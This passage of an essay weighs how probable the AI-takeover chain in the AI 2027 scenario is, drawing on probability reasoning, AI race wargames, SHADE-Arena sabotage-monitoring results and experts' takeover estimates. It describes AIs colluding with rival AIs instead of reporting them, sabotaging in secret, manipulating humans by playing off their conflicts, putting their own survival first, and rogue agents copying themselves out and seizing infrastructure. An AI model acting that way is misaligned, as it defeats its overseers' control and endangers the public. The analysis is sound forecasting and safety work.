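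In an Anthropic experiment, Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings for them in an office market, and the stronger models got better prices. The employees with weaker models generally didn't notice they had done worse. China's leaders are in a similar position when they sign the treaty in the 2026 scenario, except that their AI is also working against them.

The evidence is more encouraging for models assigned to monitor another AI. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues had some models attempt hidden sabotage while others monitored them. Given one run with sabotage and one without, the best monitor rated the sabotaged run as more suspicious about 87 per cent of the time. The monitors did report other AIs, and their mistakes look more like limited ability than collusion. However, all the models in these experiments are now outdated, and none of the monitors had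 anything to gain by staying silent, whereas DeepCent-2 would give up a share of the universe if it reported the other AI.

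## How probable the whole chain is

The race ending of *AI 2027* requires all five steps toward a handover. Each could happen, but the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, and estimating how much less likely it is takes some care.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Details make a story easier to imagine, but each one is another way for the story to be wrong. "China blockades Taiwan and the Pentagon puts an AI in command" can't be more probable than "the Pentagon puts an AI in command", because every future that fits the first description also fits the second. Psychologists call it the *conjunction fallacy* when people judge the longer description more probable.

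Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the fallacy, tested it on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

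*AI 2027* gives a reason for almost everything that happens in it, and those reasons can be useful evidence. Someone who had never thought about how an AI might win over generals could sensibly raise their estimate of a military handover after reading one believable way it could happen. But they would be wrong to think that the particular sequence, with its theft in February and its vote in October, was more likely than a handover in general.

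*AI 2027* was not expected to come true in detail. It compares its scenario to military war games about Taiwan, and says that writing out the whole picture revealed overlooked questions and connections. For example, the plan "we'll pause if the AI misbehaves" leaves out who votes on the pause, what evidence they have and how far behind the rival is, and a writer has to decide all three. Mowshowitz tests plans in a similar way, by asking whether they would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and also if it came later. Exposing weak plans is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, but a scenario that does so may still be very improbable.

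### When multiplying misleads

The usual way to avoid the conjunction fallacy is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Five steps with a 60 per cent chance each give about 8 per cent for the whole chain. The method works if each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. If people estimate each step by itself, the answer can be far too low.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance, and he won. One result can't refute a 2 per cent forecast, but the stages were clearly not independent, because a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

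The steps toward a handover may depend on each other in a similar way, through the speed of takeoff. If AI improves very fast, a two-month lead looks decisive, generals have less time to think, and factories gain more by letting AI plan for them. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that takeoff is fast and each of the five steps has a 0.95 chance. Otherwise each has a 0.5 chance. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The chance of the whole chain is then

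0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.232 + 0.022 ≈ 0.25.

Someone who didn't know about the common cause would treat the five steps as independent. The average chance of each step is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635, so they would put the chance of all five at 0.635⁵, or about 0.10. This is too low because each step that happens is evidence that takeoff is fast, which makes the next step more likely.

| Step | Chance that takeoff is fast, once the earlier steps have happened | Chance of this step |
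|---|---|---|
| A suspect AI stays in use | 30% | 64% |
| The crisis is well timed | 45% | 70% |
| Armed forces delegate | 61% | 77% |
| Industry and regulators delegate | 75% | 84% |
| The rivals' AIs cooperate | 85% | 88% |

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Using 0.2 for fast takeoff would lower the answer from 25 to 18 per cent, and using 0.5 would raise it to 40. The 0.95 chance given to each step in the fast world matters even more. Lowering it to 0.8 would reduce the chance of the whole chain to 12 per cent. It is hard to defend 0.95 for every step, especially the second, because the date of a war over Taiwan depends on elections and military readiness as well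 as on AI.

Steps can also work against each other, in which case multiplying their average probabilities overstates the chance of the whole chain. Open war would push armies to delegate, but it would also close the diplomatic channels through which Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could reach a deal. Suppose war and cold hostility are equally likely. In war, armies delegate with probability 0.9 and the AIs make a deal with probability 0.3, and in cold hostility the two probabilities are swapped. Each step has an average probability of 0.6, and multiplying these averages gives 36 per cent, but the chance of both steps happening is 27 per cent in either case.

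### More than one route

A low probability for one story is only slightly reassuring if other stories lead to the same outcome. In the illustrative model, the full chain has a 25 per cent chance. The Loss of Control story needs neither a well-timed crisis nor armies that delegate, and its three remaining steps together have a 34 per cent chance. The Production Web, which consists almost entirely of industrial delegation, has a 64 per cent chance. That figure is probably too high, because industry would have to delegate much more without the pressure of a war.

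These figures can't be added up, because any future in which all five steps happen also contains the three steps of Loss of Control. More distinct routes can also overlap. If three routes each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 30 per cent if no two can happen together, 27 per cent if they are independent and 10 per cent if they always happen together. Since a fast takeoff would make most of the routes more likely, the lower part of that range seems more realistic.

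*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa where participants also treated the routes as separate. About 30 people, including researchers and security and intelligence officials, considered five futures. Gradual loss of human decision-making, war between states with controllable superintelligence, and a rogue superintelligence each appeared in a different one. A government that planned only for the sequence in *AI 2027* would be unprepared for most of what the participants discussed.

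### What the crisis adds

To find out how much a great-power crisis adds to the chance of a handover, one has to compare two versions of the same world that differ only in whether the crisis happens:

added effect = (chance of handover with a crisis) − (chance of handover without one).

The effect can be large, small or negative, as three invented cases show.

| Case | Without a crisis | With a crisis | Added effect |
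|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders give up control only under threat | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| Competition alone nearly suffices | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| The crisis may destroy chips or alarm leaders | 60% | 42% | −18 points |

In the third case, 40 per cent of crises wreck the chip factories before AI is ready, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of handover. Another 20 per cent frighten leaders into a pause, with a 20 per cent chance of handover later. The remaining 40 per cent leave the chips intact and make everyone more afraid, with an 85 per cent chance of handover. The overall chance of handover is 4 + 4 + 34 = 42 per cent. The Ottawa workshop's paper on possible futures allows for something like the first kind of crisis. It describes a stall in AI progress as unlikely, but suggests that a global catastrophe could cause one.

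The first case seems closest to the truth for weapons, since leaders have strong reasons to keep control of them in peacetime. The second may be closer for companies, which face competition every day. If institutions change slowly, a crisis would matter more in industry too, because the handover might take decades without one.

Even if a crisis would make a handover much more likely, it may add little to the overall risk, because the crisis may not happen. With a 20 per cent chance of a crisis, the total risk in the first case is 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 17 per cent. In the second case, the possibility of a crisis raises the total only from 60 to 61 per cent, so preventing a crisis would barely reduce the risk of a handover.

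It would be easy to overestimate how much a crisis raises the chance of a handover, because a fast takeoff could make both more likely. Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff is 30 per cent. The chance of a crisis is 50 per cent in a fast takeoff and 10 per cent in a slow one. The chance of a handover is 80 per cent in a fast takeoff and 20 per cent in a slow one, whether or not there is a crisis. About 61 per cent of the futures with a crisis would still end in a handover, compared with 32 per cent of those without one. Such a correlation could easily arise in reality if Beijing blockaded Taiwan because American AI was improving so fast.

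### Exercises that play out an AI race

Researchers can't measure the effect of a crisis by experiment, but people can play through one repeatedly in a game. The largest set of results comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two of the four teams played the American and Chinese governments and the other two played technology companies. Each turn covered two years. The teams chose their actions without knowing the others' choices, then a facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

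No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all the games. Many players knew about the dangers of AI, and companies often spent their turns telling governments how important safety was. Some games included a pause at an earlier stage, and those tended to end better. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and at least one party usually defected.

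In these games, the AI race often caused the crisis. In quite a few of them, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. In about a third of the more recent games, competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and take over TSMC's factories. This slowed AI down but didn't stop it, and military conflict never improved the ending. Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about war, mainly because the losing side might see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence.

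The absence of any delay in the 43 games is some evidence for the first step, because even players who worried about safety didn't stop once they were close to winning. It would suggest that the chance of a delay was below about 7 per cent if the games were a random sample of real decisions, but they were not. The game has victory conditions, and a team that holds back its AI may lose. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to surprise the players, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped to design the game and wrote the study, and they filled in reports on only 17 of the games.

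The AI Futures Project's exercise builds in more of the *AI 2027* scenario. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players, including a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice for its values, which made it willing to put its own survival above the good of humanity. A session like this can't provide evidence about how fast takeoff will be or whether AI will be misaligned, because the rules set the pace and the dice determine the AI's values. It can show what a president overlooks when advisers keep bringing bad news.

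One participant compared two other sessions that tested whether a careful government could prevent a takeover. In "Plan A", a worried and competent American government led an agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent one, while the other players acted roughly as they expected their characters would, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer a leader in AI that didn't want to stop. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

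This fits the argument that Washington must take the first step, but each version was played only once. "Optimal China" also started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and Kokotajlo thought its players could have been bolder. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres during the game, which made Taiwan's new chips even more valuable. The AIs won partly through persuasion, using any conflict between humans to get what they wanted. But the person playing the AI decides how to use its advice, and the other players know the game is about AI takeover. Real officials might be much more trusting, or might find a machine less persuasive than a colleague across the table.

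RAND's exercise included more people with government experience. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through systems around the world.

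The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to move against China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could make an enemy of the country whose help it needed most.

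The participants in RAND's exercise responded to the crisis by looking for ways to shut down infected machines, isolate data centres and keep backups for critical infrastructure, which is close to the opposite of a handover. However, the AI in Robot Insurgency was openly destructive and didn't communicate with anyone. The generals in *AI 2027* face an AI that has served them well and offers to protect them from China, and the exercise didn't test how officials would treat an AI like that.

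None of the players in these exercises had to bankrupt a real company by pausing or explain to voters why a rival had won, and a wrong decision would not have killed anyone they knew. The first two pressures could make real leaders less careful than the players, and the third could make them more careful, so it is hard to say which way they would differ overall. The number of games that end in disaster is therefore weak evidence of how often real crises would.

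### Published probabilities of takeover

Some experts have estimated the chance of an AI takeover directly. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than one person against the American armed forces.

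A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The two statements are fairly consistent, since a constant risk of about 21 per cent a year adds up to an even chance over three years. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

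Christiano's main short-term worry, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is the growing automation of AI research, and his warning doesn't depend on a great-power crisis. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the path Christiano has in mind, in which a swarm of rogue AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself out, takes over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrows the government. Because this is a seizure of power, even someone who accepted Christiano's figures in full couldn't use them as the probability of a handover.

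Rivalry with China matters in Christiano's account because it makes stopping harder. He argued that a company that slowed down for safety could lose its models or methods to thieves, who would then race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms now, before there is anything so dangerous to steal, whereas OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* treats the threat from China as a reason to keep going.

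Other published figures are easy to confuse with his but concern different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). People could survive an AI takeover, so a takeover should be at least as probable as extinction by AIs that have taken over. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of six premises, none of them about a war, each on the assumption that the earlier ones held. He multiplied them to get a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent.

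| Who | Event | Probability | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than 1% | None stated |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | About 50% | Development as fast as possible |
| Lifland | Takeover by misaligned AI | 75% in a race, 28% under Plan A | Whether the United States and China slow down |
| Critch | People gradually give up control until they die out, this century | 10% or more | Competing cultures |
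| Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% | None |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 10% "not unreasonable" | None stated |

An estimate can depend as much on which event is being forecast as on which expert is forecasting it. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover but a 46 per cent chance that humanity would in some way irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Mowshowitz also distinguishes between when people can no longer change the outcome and when AIs are visibly in charge. He considers it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control during 2027. In *AI 2027* those two points are more than a year apart, so two people who agreed about everything in the story could still give different dates for the takeover.

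Lifland's two figures come closest to measuring what rivalry adds. He expects a difference of 47 points between an unrestrained race and an enforced slowdown, neither of which requires a war. Both figures are one person's guesses, and some of the gap may not be due to the race, because a world able to agree on Plan A would probably be better governed in other ways too.

Christiano's path doesn't start with an international crisis, but conflict between people could help the AI follow it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in which he said that an AI trying to escape control could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the AI down, people might not know whether the AI, a technology company or the government itself was causing the trouble. RAND's participants were in this position in their first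 turn, when some of the responses they considered would have set the United States against China while the AI spread.
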